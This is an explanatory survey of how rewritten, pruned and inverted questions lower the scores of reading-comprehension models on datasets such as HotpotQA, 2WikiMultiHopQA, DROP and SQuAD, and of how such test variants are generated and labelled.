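# How rewritten questions change the answers of reading-comprehension models, and whether training on reasoning helps

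## Passages, multi-step questions and three kinds of rewrite

Reading comprehension, in artificial intelligence research, is the task of answering a question from a passage that comes with it. Researchers use it to test how well a model understands text, since the passage holds everything the answer needs and a program can check the answer against a key. (A closed-book question comes without a passage, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training.)

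A model that does well on a set of questions can do much worse on the same passage when someone rewords a question, cuts it down to one of its steps, or turns it into its opposite. One proposed remedy is reasoning supervision, which trains the model on the steps or evidence behind each answer as well as on the answer. Researchers disagree about whether learning the steps helps a model answer correctly when the question changes. Most of the directly relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used fairly small models that researchers had fine-tuned (given extra training) on one dataset.

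### A bridge question and a comparison question

Here is an invented passage, with its sentences numbered:

> (1) *The Glass Harbour* is a 1961 film by Marta Lindqvist. (2) *Night Ferry* is a 1974 film by Paul Okoro. (3) Lindqvist, a director and painter, was born in Port Ellery, Canada. (4) Okoro trained as an engineer before making films.

"Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?" is a multi-hop question because answering it means combining facts from two places in the text. It is also a bridge question, because one step depends on the answer to another. You have to identify the director, Marta Lindqvist, before you can look up her birthplace, Port Ellery.

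"Which film came out first, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*?" is a comparison question. It also needs two facts, the films' release years, but you can look them up in either order. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines multi-step reasoning as a chain in which each intermediate conclusion is a necessary premise for the next. The bridge question fits this definition exactly, but the comparison question fits it only loosely.

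### HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA

Two datasets supply most of the questions in this literature. For the older one, *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed paid online workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for questions that needed both, and collected 112,779 questions. In the dataset's reading-comprehension form, each question comes with the two paragraphs the worker saw and eight distractors, which a search program picked because their wording resembles the question. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, called supporting facts. In the invented passage, sentences 1 and 3 are the supporting facts for the bridge question, and sentences 1 and 2 for the comparison question.

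*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, or 2Wiki, a dataset built mostly by program. The program filled question templates with facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. It also combined triples using 28 logical rules. It could use two "father" triples, for instance, to generate a question about who someone's paternal grandfather was. For a bridge question, the first paragraph had to mention the linking person or thing but not the answer, and the second had to contain the answer. The dataset has 192,606 questions, again with ten paragraphs each. Most questions need two of these paragraphs, but those that compare, say, the directors of two films need four.

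Each 2Wiki question comes with supporting facts and fact triples. The triples for the bridge question above would be (*The Glass Harbour*, director, Marta Lindqvist) and (Marta Lindqvist, place of birth, Port Ellery). The triples for the comparison question would contain the two release dates but not the step of comparing them.

Building questions this way introduces errors because the program checked only that the object of a triple appeared in the subject's article. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the matching sentence only described her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. The researchers found this kind of mismatch in eight of the 100 training questions they checked by hand.

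HotpotQA is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), which pairs large language models with automatically built networks of facts, tests on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a current model may well answer some of their questions from memory even when it is given the paragraphs.

### Scoring an answer

The usual scores are exact match (EM) and F1. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced an earlier and simpler reading-comprehension dataset, defines both. Ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", EM gives full credit if the model's answer exactly matches a correct answer and no credit otherwise, while F1 gives credit for overlapping words.

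Suppose the key for the bridge question is "Port Ellery" and the model answers "Port Ellery, Canada". EM is 0. Two of the model's three words are in the key, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the key are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 2 × (2/3) × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Dataset averages of both scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100.

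EM marks some answers wrong that any human marker would accept. On *SQuAD*, people scored only 77.0 EM, compared with 86.8 F1, mostly because they included or left out an inessential phrase.

### What each rewrite does to the answer

| Question | Kind | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born? | Original (bridge) | Port Ellery |
| What is the birthplace of the person who directed *The Glass Harbour*? | Paraphrase | Port Ellery |
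| Who directed *The Glass Harbour*? | Sub-question, first step | Marta Lindqvist |
| Where was Marta Lindqvist born? | Sub-question, last step | Port Ellery |
| Which film came out first, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*? | Original (comparison) | *The Glass Harbour* |
| Which is the earlier film, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*? | Paraphrase | *The Glass Harbour* |
| Which film came out later, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*? | Inverted question | *Night Ferry* |
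| When did *Night Ferry* come out? | Sub-question | 1974 |

Only the paraphrase preserves the question's meaning. An inverted question changes the answer to the other candidate. A sub-question changes the answer to an intermediate result, unless it is the last step of a bridge question. For example, "Where was Marta Lindqvist born?" has the same answer as the original question, but it already names the director, so only one step remains.

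A paraphrase tests whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, while an inverted question tests whether it fails to change its answer when it should. A model that ignored the words "first" and "later" would give the same answer to every paraphrase of the comparison question, but it would get every inversion of a correctly answered question wrong. So a good result on one kind of rewrite is weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

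Papers in this area use terms inconsistently. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use "contrast set" for examples close to an original, made by small, meaningful changes that typically alter the correct answer. They distinguish these from adversarial examples, which in their usage change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. But Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, call their sub-questions and inverted questions "adversarial", although most of these have new answers. In work on multi-hop questions, the word usually means only that someone altered the question to expose a weakness.

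### Shortcuts

A model can get the original question right by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that leads to the right answer without the intended reasoning. In the invented passage, the words "director" and "born" from the bridge question both occur in sentence 3, right beside "Port Ellery", so a model can answer by matching those words and ignoring which film the question names. If the question instead asks where the director of *Night Ferry* was born, a model relying on that match will give "Port Ellery" again, though the passage does not contain the answer.

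Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this word-overlap shortcut in 26 of the 50 HotpotQA bridge questions they examined. One of these is about the title that the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote by the football body IFFHS. Only one of the supplied paragraphs matches the description of the vote, so a model can find the answer without working out who the father is. When the researchers added paragraphs that matched the question's wording but led to a false answer, the EM of a standard model trained on answers alone fell from 42.32 to 26.67.

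How common the shortcut is depends on the dataset and the counting method. In their 2023 study, Ho and colleagues automatically compared each question with the words on either side of the answer. This check flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions in a small subset of HotpotQA and only 56 of 5,791 in 2Wiki.

A model trained on 2Wiki may also learn to rely on the position of the answer. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a language model from Google, only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 85.81 F1 on new questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.12 when the answer came later. BERT trained on the full dataset showed no such gap. However, Ho and colleagues found that supporting facts in 2Wiki tend to be in first sentences, more so than in HotpotQA and most of all for comparison questions. In the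 invented passage, a model that relies on first sentences would answer *The Glass Harbour* to both the comparison question and its inversion, but would be right only on the comparison question.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested HotpotQA with a model that processed each paragraph separately and kept the most promising answer. It could not combine information across paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1, close to the best multi-hop models at the time. On 200 bridge questions, people scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 F1 when one of the two needed paragraphs was missing. The model had more trouble with comparison questions, and did little better than chance on those that required both facts.

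2Wiki's makers ran a similar model, which scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on their own dataset. They took this as a sign that more of their questions need several steps. They are probably right, but part of the gap may come from how they split the data, because they had moved all questions solvable by a single-paragraph model into the training set.

In the 2023 experiments by Ho and colleagues, training on fact triples did not help with sub-questions and inverted questions. Reasoning supervision of this kind ought to help, because a model that must also produce (*The Glass Harbour*, director, Marta Lindqvist) cannot ignore the film. But what the model learns may not carry over to a changed question.

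### Average accuracy, relative drop and consistency

Take five questions, each with one variant, and four imaginary models. "Both" means that the model got the original and its variant right.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average accuracy | Relative drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | both | original only | original only | original only | 7/10 | 60% | 2/5 |
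| B | both | both | original only | original only | variant only | 7/10 | 25% | 2/5 |
| C | both | both | both | original only | neither | 7/10 | 25% | 3/5 |
| D | both | both | neither | neither | neither | 4/10 | 0% | 2/5 |

Relative drop is the score on the originals minus the score on the variants, divided by the score on the originals. Consistency is the share of originals for which the model answers the original and all its variants correctly.

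A, B and C have the same average accuracy. Relative drop differs between A and B, but only consistency differs between B and C. D has the best relative drop of the four, although it gets most questions wrong. If D had solved the variants of Q3 and Q4 instead of those of Q1 and Q2, its relative drop would still be zero, but its consistency would fall to zero.

Accuracy also limits what consistency can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work this out for *n* pairs and *a* correct answers among the 2*n* questions. The number of fully correct pairs, *c*, can be no lower than *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and no higher than half of *a*, rounded down. For five pairs and seven correct answers, *c* is 2 or 3. If the correct answers fell at random, the probability of each value would be

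C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) ÷ C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. That gives 80/120 for two pairs and 40/120 for three. So A and B did what scattered luck would do two times in three, and C did as well as its accuracy allows. The formula treats every question as equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović concede is not true in practice.

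Published consistency figures depend on how answers are scored and how many variants each original has. *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) generates contrast sets by program and counts an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.8, so "Port Ellery, Canada" would just pass. The paper's BERT-based model scored 82.2 F1 on HotpotQA originals and 49.9 on the variants, with a consistency of 43.1%. Consistency is harder to achieve with more variants per original, so figures from sets built differently can't be compared directly. Even perfect consistency would not prove understanding. Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal faults but can't show that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible variant.

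Many results are available only as averages. In the 2023 study by Ho and colleagues, a model trained on 2Wiki answers alone scored 72.03 EM on the original questions and 37.09 on a set of sub-questions and inverted questions, a relative drop of 48.51%. The two sets are the same size. If each original has one variant, consistency (the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly) could be anywhere from about 9% to 37%.

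## How rewritten test questions are generated and given correct answers

Anyone who changes a test question usually has to work out a new correct answer, unless the rewrite is a paraphrase. If that answer is wrong, good models lose points for answering correctly. Researchers write the new questions by hand, fill in templates, apply rules to a list of the steps needed to answer the original question, or prompt a language model.

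### Writing variants by hand

Gardner and colleagues recommended that the people who built a dataset should also write its contrast sets, because they know best what it was meant to test. They tried this on ten datasets, including DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage. Three annotators spent about 16 hours writing and checking 947 DROP variants, which formed 623 contrast sets. The annotators added reasoning steps, swapped words such as "shortest" and "longest", and changed the order of events. Each variant took one to three minutes on most of the datasets.

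MTMSN, a DROP model built on BERT, fell from 79.9 F1 on the original questions to 54.2 on the variants, with a consistency of 39.0%. A fall like this could also mean that the variants were harder or had bad labels. To check, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the other datasets, and nobody answered variants they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on these datasets, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. They did not do this for DROP, so its labels were not checked in this way.

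Gardner and colleagues doubted that this work could be automated. Rewording a question is easy to automate, but changing its answer, and knowing the new answer, in most cases "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". *Break, Perturb, Build*, the pipeline that Geva and colleagues published a year later, partly avoids this problem by working on one reasoning step at a time. Sometimes the new answer follows by logic. Otherwise the pipeline needs a model that can answer single steps, which is easier than answering the whole question.

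### A question as a list of steps

The pipeline depends on a notation called QDMR (Question Decomposition Meaning Representation), which Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, introduced. It turns a question into an ordered list of short phrases, each of which performs one operation. "#1" stands for the result of step 1. The bridge question about the director of *The Glass Harbour* becomes:

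1. the director of *The Glass Harbour*
2. where #1 was born

The comparison question about the two films becomes:

1. when *The Glass Harbour* came out
2. when *Night Ferry* came out
3. which is first of #1, #2

The steps use 13 operations, including selecting things, filtering them, looking up a property, counting, comparing and doing arithmetic. A step can refer only to earlier steps. The list of steps describes what to find without mentioning the passage, so the same notation works for questions about databases and images.

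Crowd workers wrote decompositions for the 83,978 questions in BREAK, which come from ten datasets. A quality check found 97.4% of the decompositions correct. Strict QDMR would split "the director of *The Glass Harbour*" into two steps, one for the film and one for its director. For reading comprehension, Wolfson and colleagues also allowed a coarser version that merges such steps, because questions in these datasets often share long phrases with the passage, and a model that handles each fragment separately has more chances to go wrong. All 10,575 HotpotQA decompositions in BREAK are of the coarser kind.

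*Operadic consistency* (2026) still uses BREAK's two-step decompositions to test language models on DROP and on closed-book questions from HotpotQA. However, BREAK has correct answers only for the whole question, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes. It would list the final answer, "Port Ellery", but not the intermediate answer, "Marta Lindqvist", so anyone who turns a step into a test question has to get its answer from somewhere else.

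### Six rules for changing the steps

*Break, Perturb, Build* has four stages:

1. A language model (BART, fine-tuned on about 23,800 questions and their decompositions) parses the question into steps.
2. A program changes the steps by rule.
3. A second BART model, trained in the opposite direction, writes a question from the changed steps.
4. The program works out the new answer.

The second stage uses six rules. The examples below refer to the invented passage, except for the one on arithmetic.

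| Rule | Change | Example of a new question | Usual source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | Adds a yes/no comparison to a question with a numeric answer | "How many years after *The Glass Harbour* did *Night Ferry* come out?" becomes "Did *Night Ferry* come out more than ten years after *The Glass Harbour*?" | Comparing the old answer, 13, with 10 |
| ChangeLast | Replaces the type of the last step | "Which film came out first?" becomes "How many years apart did the films come out?" | Second reading model |
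| ReplaceArith | Swaps addition and subtraction | "How many more Hindi than Kannada speakers are there?" becomes "How many Hindi and Kannada speakers are there in total?" | Finding the two numbers in the passage |
| ReplaceBool | Changes "both" to "neither" | "Are both works films?" becomes "Is neither work a film?" | Logic |
| ReplaceComp | Flips a comparison | "Which film came out first?" becomes "Which film came out later?" | Logic: the other candidate |
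| PruneStep | Removes a step | "Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?" becomes "Who directed *The Glass Harbour*?" | Second reading model |

Some of the logical shortcuts work in only one direction. For example, if the original question asks whether two statements are both true and the rewritten one asks whether neither is true, a "yes" to the original becomes a "no". A "no" to the original doesn't determine the new answer, because one of the statements might still be true. As a result, every answer this shortcut derives is "no", and a model that always answered "no" would get all of them right.

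For arithmetic questions, the program looks for two numbers in the passage whose sum or difference gives the original answer, then performs the opposite operation on them to get the new answer. It drops the question if more than one pair fits, or if the original answer is below 10, because the original question might then have involved counting instead.

### A flipped comparison and a pruned step

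For example, the original question might be "Which film came out first, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*?", with the answer *The Glass Harbour*. The parser produces the three steps shown earlier. ReplaceComp changes the third to "which is last of #1, #2", and the question writer turns the steps into something like "Which film came out later, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*?" To label the new question, the program finds the two candidates in the original question and picks the one that was not the answer, *Night Ferry*. It does this without using the passage or the films' release dates.

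For the question "Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?", PruneStep deletes "where #1 was born", which leaves "the director of *The Glass Harbour*". From this, the question writer produces "Who directed *The Glass Harbour*?" The original answer, Port Ellery, doesn't answer the new question, so the program passes the remaining step and the passage to a second reading model, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), which Geva and colleagues had fine-tuned on SQuAD and a dataset of yes/no questions. The model should return "Marta Lindqvist", and its answer becomes the label. When several steps remain, the program answers them in order and puts each result into the next step. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) does the same with current language models, filling "In what city was [answer_1] born?" with the answer to the previous question.

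The second reading model supplied 61.8% of the answers in the HotpotQA test set but only 5.8% in the DROP set. Most of the DROP variants are yes/no comparisons, which can be answered using only the original question's answer and a number.

A wrong answer from this model becomes a wrong label. If it picked "Paul Okoro", a tested model that correctly answered "Marta Lindqvist" would get no credit, and one that took the same shortcut would be marked correct. The program discards some suspicious answers, such as those longer than eight words or text answers where the next step needs a number. It also discards kinds of steps that often went wrong in a manual check, such as looking up a non-numeric property of an earlier result ("where #1 was born"), so the surviving HotpotQA sub-questions probably lean toward first steps.

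### Constraints in place of answers

Sometimes the program can't work out the new answer but can still rule some answers out. Suppose the answer to "How many more Hindi than Kannada speakers are there?" is 40, and the rewritten question asks for the total. Neither number can be negative, so the total must be at least 40, and a model that answers 25 is wrong. Geva and colleagues call this an answer constraint. They use four: the answer must be a number, yes or no, at least the original answer, or at most the original answer.

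The DROP set has 3,323 constraints and the HotpotQA set 550, nearly all of which require only a yes or a no. Adding them to the contrast sets lowered the consistency of TASE, a model fine-tuned on DROP, from 35.7% to 33.7%. The consistency of READER, the BERT-based model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, barely changed (43.1% to 43.0%). This is roughly as expected, because a model can meet a yes/no constraint without reading the passage.

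UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, met the arithmetic constraint in 83% of cases with an upper limit on the answer but in only 67.4% of those with a lower limit. It seems to favor small numbers.

### How many labels are right

To estimate the quality of the generated questions, Geva and colleagues had three crowd workers check each question in a sample and went with the majority. The workers approved 85% of the DROP sample, 89% of the HotpotQA sample and 90.3% of the sample from IIRC, a dataset whose main passages leave out some of the needed information. The rate depends heavily on the rule:

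| Rule | DROP variants | Judged valid | HotpotQA variants | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | 56,205 | 97.2% | 2,754 | 98% |
| ChangeLast | 85 | 55.1% | 408 | 84.5% |
| ReplaceArith | 390 | 79.6% | none | n/a |
| ReplaceBool | none | n/a | 127 | 97.6% |
| ReplaceComp | 1,126 | 90.2% | 362 | 88.5% |
| PruneStep | 3,425 | 82.4% | 3,777 | 85.8% |

(The HotpotQA counts add up to 7,428, but the paper gives a total of 8,488. The missing 1,060 are probably pruned steps, because adding them there also reproduces the 61.8% share of answers from the second reading model.)

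Even flipped comparisons, whose answers follow by logic, fail about one time in ten because the parse or the wording can be wrong. One of the paper's examples is the question "which group in the county from the county is larger". Parsing seems to be the smaller problem. The researchers inspected HotpotQA questions that the workers had rejected and found that 82.9% of the parses were correct.

Bad labels alone don't explain why models do worse on the new questions. A model that answered every valid question correctly would score at least the share of valid questions, even if it scored zero on every invalid one. That share is about 90% for HotpotQA, when the rules are weighted by how often they occur. It is about 83% for DROP, because the researchers did not test TASE on the yes/no comparisons, which have the cleanest labels. TASE scored 54.8 F1 and READER 49.9, both far below these minimums.

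But neither model is perfect on the original questions, so a fairer baseline is for each model to keep its original score on valid questions and score zero on the rest. TASE's original score of 83.5 would then fall to about 70, and READER's 82.2 to about 74. On that basis, bad labels could account for almost half of TASE's drop and a quarter of READER's. This is a rough upper estimate, since models can still score points on faulty questions.

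The scores on hand-approved questions support the same conclusion. TASE scored 65.9 on these questions and 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of rules, while READER scored 58.1 and 54.5. Cleaning up the labels raises the scores, but both models remain well below their original scores.

Consistency is more sensitive to bad labels, because a single wrong label can make a model fail a whole set of questions. The original HotpotQA questions that have variants have 1.6 on average. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a model that answers every question correctly could score only about 84% on consistency, compared with READER's 43.1%.

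### What the tested models got wrong

Geva and colleagues gave the models only the text they needed, so difficulty finding the right paragraph can't explain the failures. On IIRC, a version of TASE trained on that dataset fell from 69.9 to 33.7 F1, with a consistency of 24.3%.

Results differ greatly between rules, which the averages don't show. READER lost 80 to 90 points on the yes/no questions that AppendBool and ReplaceBool produced. These questions make up about a third of the HotpotQA set, enough to explain most of READER's 32-point drop there. With fewer of them, READER would have looked much more robust. Their wording may also have contributed to the drop, because many begin with "If" where a person would write "Did" or "Is".

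The two models had opposite results on questions made by pruning steps. TASE lost almost 50 points on these questions from DROP, more than under any other rule, even though a pruned question requires fewer steps than the original. Incorrect labels could explain at most about 18 of those points. READER did well on the pruned questions from HotpotQA. Geva and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data, because the two models extract answers from the text in a similar way and HotpotQA includes some easy single-step questions. UnifiedQA, which was trained on a wide range of questions, did at least as well on pruned questions as on the originals. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by removing the easy questions from READER's training data.

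TASE lost 10 to 30 points on flipped comparisons and about 30 when the program swapped addition and subtraction. UnifiedQA scored almost zero in the second case.

Fine-tuning on one dataset seems to have made UnifiedQA more brittle. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning raised its F1 score on the original questions from 68.7 to 74.7 but lowered its score on the variants from 65.2 to 61.9. On IIRC, its score rose from 44.5 to 50.2 on the originals and fell from 36.5 to 20.4 on the variants. On DROP, its score on the variants fell even more sharply, from 34.9 to 8.1, but that comparison is less fair because DROP has no yes/no questions and 92% of its generated variants are yes/no questions.

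These models date from around 2020. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports results for newer models on the hand-written DROP variants. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 84.3 F1 on the originals with a consistency of 53.5%. This is better than MTMSN's 39.0%, but o3-mini still failed on nearly half of the sets. *CRiT-QA* (2026) reports that recent language models do worse on its multi-hop questions, which combine altered facts with misleading text, than on HotpotQA or 2Wiki, but cautions that the datasets differ too much for a strict comparison.

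### Keeping the question and changing the passage

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoided relabelling altogether in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*. They altered one step of a HotpotQA question, paired it with a false answer and inserted the result into the passage as a statement. In one example, the question was which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii. They inserted a sentence placing "the island of Guangzhou" southwest of the capital, and the tested model switched from the correct answer, Laysan, to Guangzhou.

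The strongest of the three models Ding and colleagues tested fell from 67.7 EM to 43.0. The correct answer stays the same as long as the inserted sentence doesn't actually answer the question. But inserting a sentence tests whether a model resists misleading text, and a model could resist it without being able to answer a flipped or pruned question.

### Variants written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have often used language models to write the rewritten questions. These models can make changes that would be hard to express as rules, but someone still has to determine the correct answers.

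Some methods set the answer before writing the question. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) starts from a chain of facts that runs through a table, a text and a fact network. Three language models each write a question for the chain, and the program picks one at random. The answer is the item at the end of the chain. Reversing the chain gives a second question with a different answer.

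The question may not match the chain. To check for this, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses a separate language model to break each question back down into single steps. "In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" should yield one question about the country (France) and one about its continent (Europe). If a step is missing or an unrelated name appears, the question is discarded. Another model then checks that only one answer is possible.

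Other researchers rely on agreement between models. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the text no longer supports an answer, keeps an altered question only if all the checking models approve it. One expert then audited 180 examples from each of its test sets. Requiring unanimous approval should catch many errors, but it may also remove useful test questions that are valid but hard for the checking models.

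Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a small model to check rewritten multiple-choice questions, mainly from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. In an earlier project on the same dataset, only 46% of the variants that a prompted model wrote passed quality control. Li and colleagues used the human judgements from that project to train the checker on three criteria: the variant makes the intended kind of change, its label is correct, and no other option is correct. They then trained a second small model to write variants that the checker would accept.

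The checker accepted 91.8% of that model's variants, while people who examined 350 of them passed 86.6%. A gap in this direction is expected, because the model had learned to write variants that the checker would accept. The checker agreed with human judgements 90.2% of the time, but this overstates how well it catches faulty variants, because most of the variants in that test were valid. The reported recall and F1 imply that it accepted roughly a third of the faulty ones. Variants that change the context so that a different option becomes correct had the lowest pass rate, at 56%.

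Gill and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write DROP questions and then add a reasoning step to each, but had people supply the answers. Three people answered each question that one of the researchers had judged valid, and the question was kept if at least two of them agreed. Requiring agreement also catches ambiguous questions, which checking the label alone might miss. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), people similarly answer questions about altered passages, and a third person settles disagreements.

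Getting valid variants took several rounds of prompt writing. After the last round, 81.2% of the added-step questions in a sample of 16 were valid, but only 65% in a sample of 100. Of the edits to the order or dates of events in a passage, 86% were valid. Language models are evidently better at preserving an answer than at adding a step. When the researchers edited CondaQA, a dataset about negation, 96.5% of the paraphrases were valid. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) reports a human check of 800 questions edited with the aim of keeping the answer, which was unchanged in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

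The share of questions judged valid also depends on the judge. In a separate comparison by Gill and colleagues, outside researchers in language processing accepted 78.1% of the model-written added-step questions and 84.4% of the hand-written ones, while one of the paper's authors accepted 53.1% of the model-written ones. So the 85 to 90% validity rate that crowd workers gave the rule-based questions may be close to what hand-written questions would get, though a stricter judge might have accepted fewer.

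Model-written questions can be valid but still too easy. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had a consistency of 34% on hand-written DROP questions with an added step and 60% on model-written ones. The figures were 60% and 76% for o3-mini, and 28% and 30% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The samples were small, with about 50 model-written pairs, but all five tested models did better on the model-written DROP questions. A good score on such a set may therefore overstate a model's robustness.

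### Cost, coverage and label error

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-writing (Gardner and colleagues) | One to three minutes per variant on most datasets | 947 DROP variants | Not measured on DROP; people lost 0.4 to 6.8 points on variants of four other datasets |
| Templates (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Low once the templates exist | 192,606 questions, limited to relations stored in Wikidata | Fact and text did not match in 8 of 100 checked questions |
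| Rules applied to steps (Geva and colleagues) | No human time to generate; a median of 31 seconds to check | 8,488 variants, from 70.2% of HotpotQA development questions | 10 to 15% of sampled questions invalid |
| Prompted language model (Gill and colleagues) | Cheap to generate; $1,744 for 1,242 human answers | Any edit a prompt can describe | 2 to 35% of edits invalid, depending on the type |
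| Trained writer and checker (Li and colleagues) | About $284, against $7,064 for the earlier human annotation | 16,800 variants | 13.4% of sampled variants invalid |

Geva and colleagues describe checking a generated question as roughly ten times faster than writing one by hand. Based on the one to three minutes that Gardner and colleagues report, the figure is closer to two to six times, and three workers checked each question. Generating questions with rules saves the most time when nobody needs to check them.

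Templates make sub-questions easier to label, because a program that builds a question from fact triples already has the intermediate answers. From (*The Glass Harbour*, director, Marta Lindqvist) it can write "Who directed *The Glass Harbour*?" and label it without a second reading model. The label is correct as long as the database matches the passage. No such triples exist for questions that people wrote, like those in HotpotQA.

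The rules also can't rewrite single-step questions such as "Where was Marta Lindqvist born?", and they produced variants for only 45.1% of the IIRC questions, compared with 63.5% on DROP. They are hard to improve on for flipped comparisons, because the answer follows by logic and a quick human check can remove the tenth that are badly worded. When a step is pruned, a model supplies the answer, so it is worth paying people to answer those questions before using them as a test.

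## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

A paraphrase test checks whether a model still answers a question correctly after it has been reworded. Rewording can slightly change what the question means. "What is the birthplace of the person who directed *The Glass Harbour*?" is a safe paraphrase of the original bridge question, but "Where does the director of *The Glass Harbour* come from?" is not, because a model could reasonably answer "Canada" and be marked wrong even though it understood the question.

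To check that a reworded question keeps its meaning, researchers ask people or a language model whether the two versions mean the same thing. They also use programs that score how similar two sentences are, or entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. These methods compare the two questions but don't show that the new one is as easy to answer as the old one.

### Gan and Ng's reworded SQuAD questions

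Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions, one ordinary and one adversarial. The models received the passage with every question.

For the ordinary set, Gan and Ng trained a model to reword a question around a suggested word or phrase from a paraphrase database. A similarity program discarded versions that were too different from the original, and two online workers rated each of 3,000 remaining versions. The workers judged 78.1% of these equivalent to the original. One sample output changes "cannot uphold" to "has not been able to uphold" in a question about the European Court of Justice, which turns a general rule into a statement about the past. Gan and Ng kept a question only if both workers agreed that the meaning was the same, and kept at most one version of each original, which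 left 1,062 questions.

The 56 adversarial questions were written by hand for passages that contain a wrong answer of the right type, such as a second year. Each one rewords the original question using words that appear near the wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage says that *Doctor Who* episodes have been televised since 1963 and that the series moved to HDTV in 2009. A model correctly answered "2009" to "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" When the question became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", it answered "1963".

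The table gives F1 scores for BERT and two older reading models.

| Model | Ordinary set: original | Reworded | Adversarial set: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The adversarial set is small, and Gan and Ng describe no outside check of its wording. BERT's EM fell by 25 points on it, a difference of only 14 questions. But all three models' scores fell far more on this set than on the ordinary one, which a few loose paraphrases are unlikely to explain. The word-overlap shortcut is a more likely explanation. Rewording a question lowers scores most when the new words match the wrong part of the passage, which seldom happens with an ordinary paraphrase.

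Word overlap doesn't explain every failure. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "associated with" with "related to" changed a model's answer from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative forces".

### Newer models with a passage

The closest recent counterpart is *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models on 1,000 SQuAD questions, again with passages. Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrote each item in two ways, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points on average, and restructuring lowered it by 2.72.

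OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (2025) scored 89.5 F1 on the original questions. It lost 3.5 points when words were replaced with synonyms and 2.4 when the questions were rearranged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) started at 94.3 and lost 2.5 points with synonyms and 2.3 with rearrangement. Larger models tended to lose less.

These results can't show how much a model loses when only the question changes, because Llama 3.3 rewrote the passage too. If it used different synonyms for the same word in the two places, it removed overlap that an ordinary paraphrase might have left alone. So although the losses are similar to BERT's 3.15 points in 2019, they don't establish that robustness has failed to improve in the seven years since.

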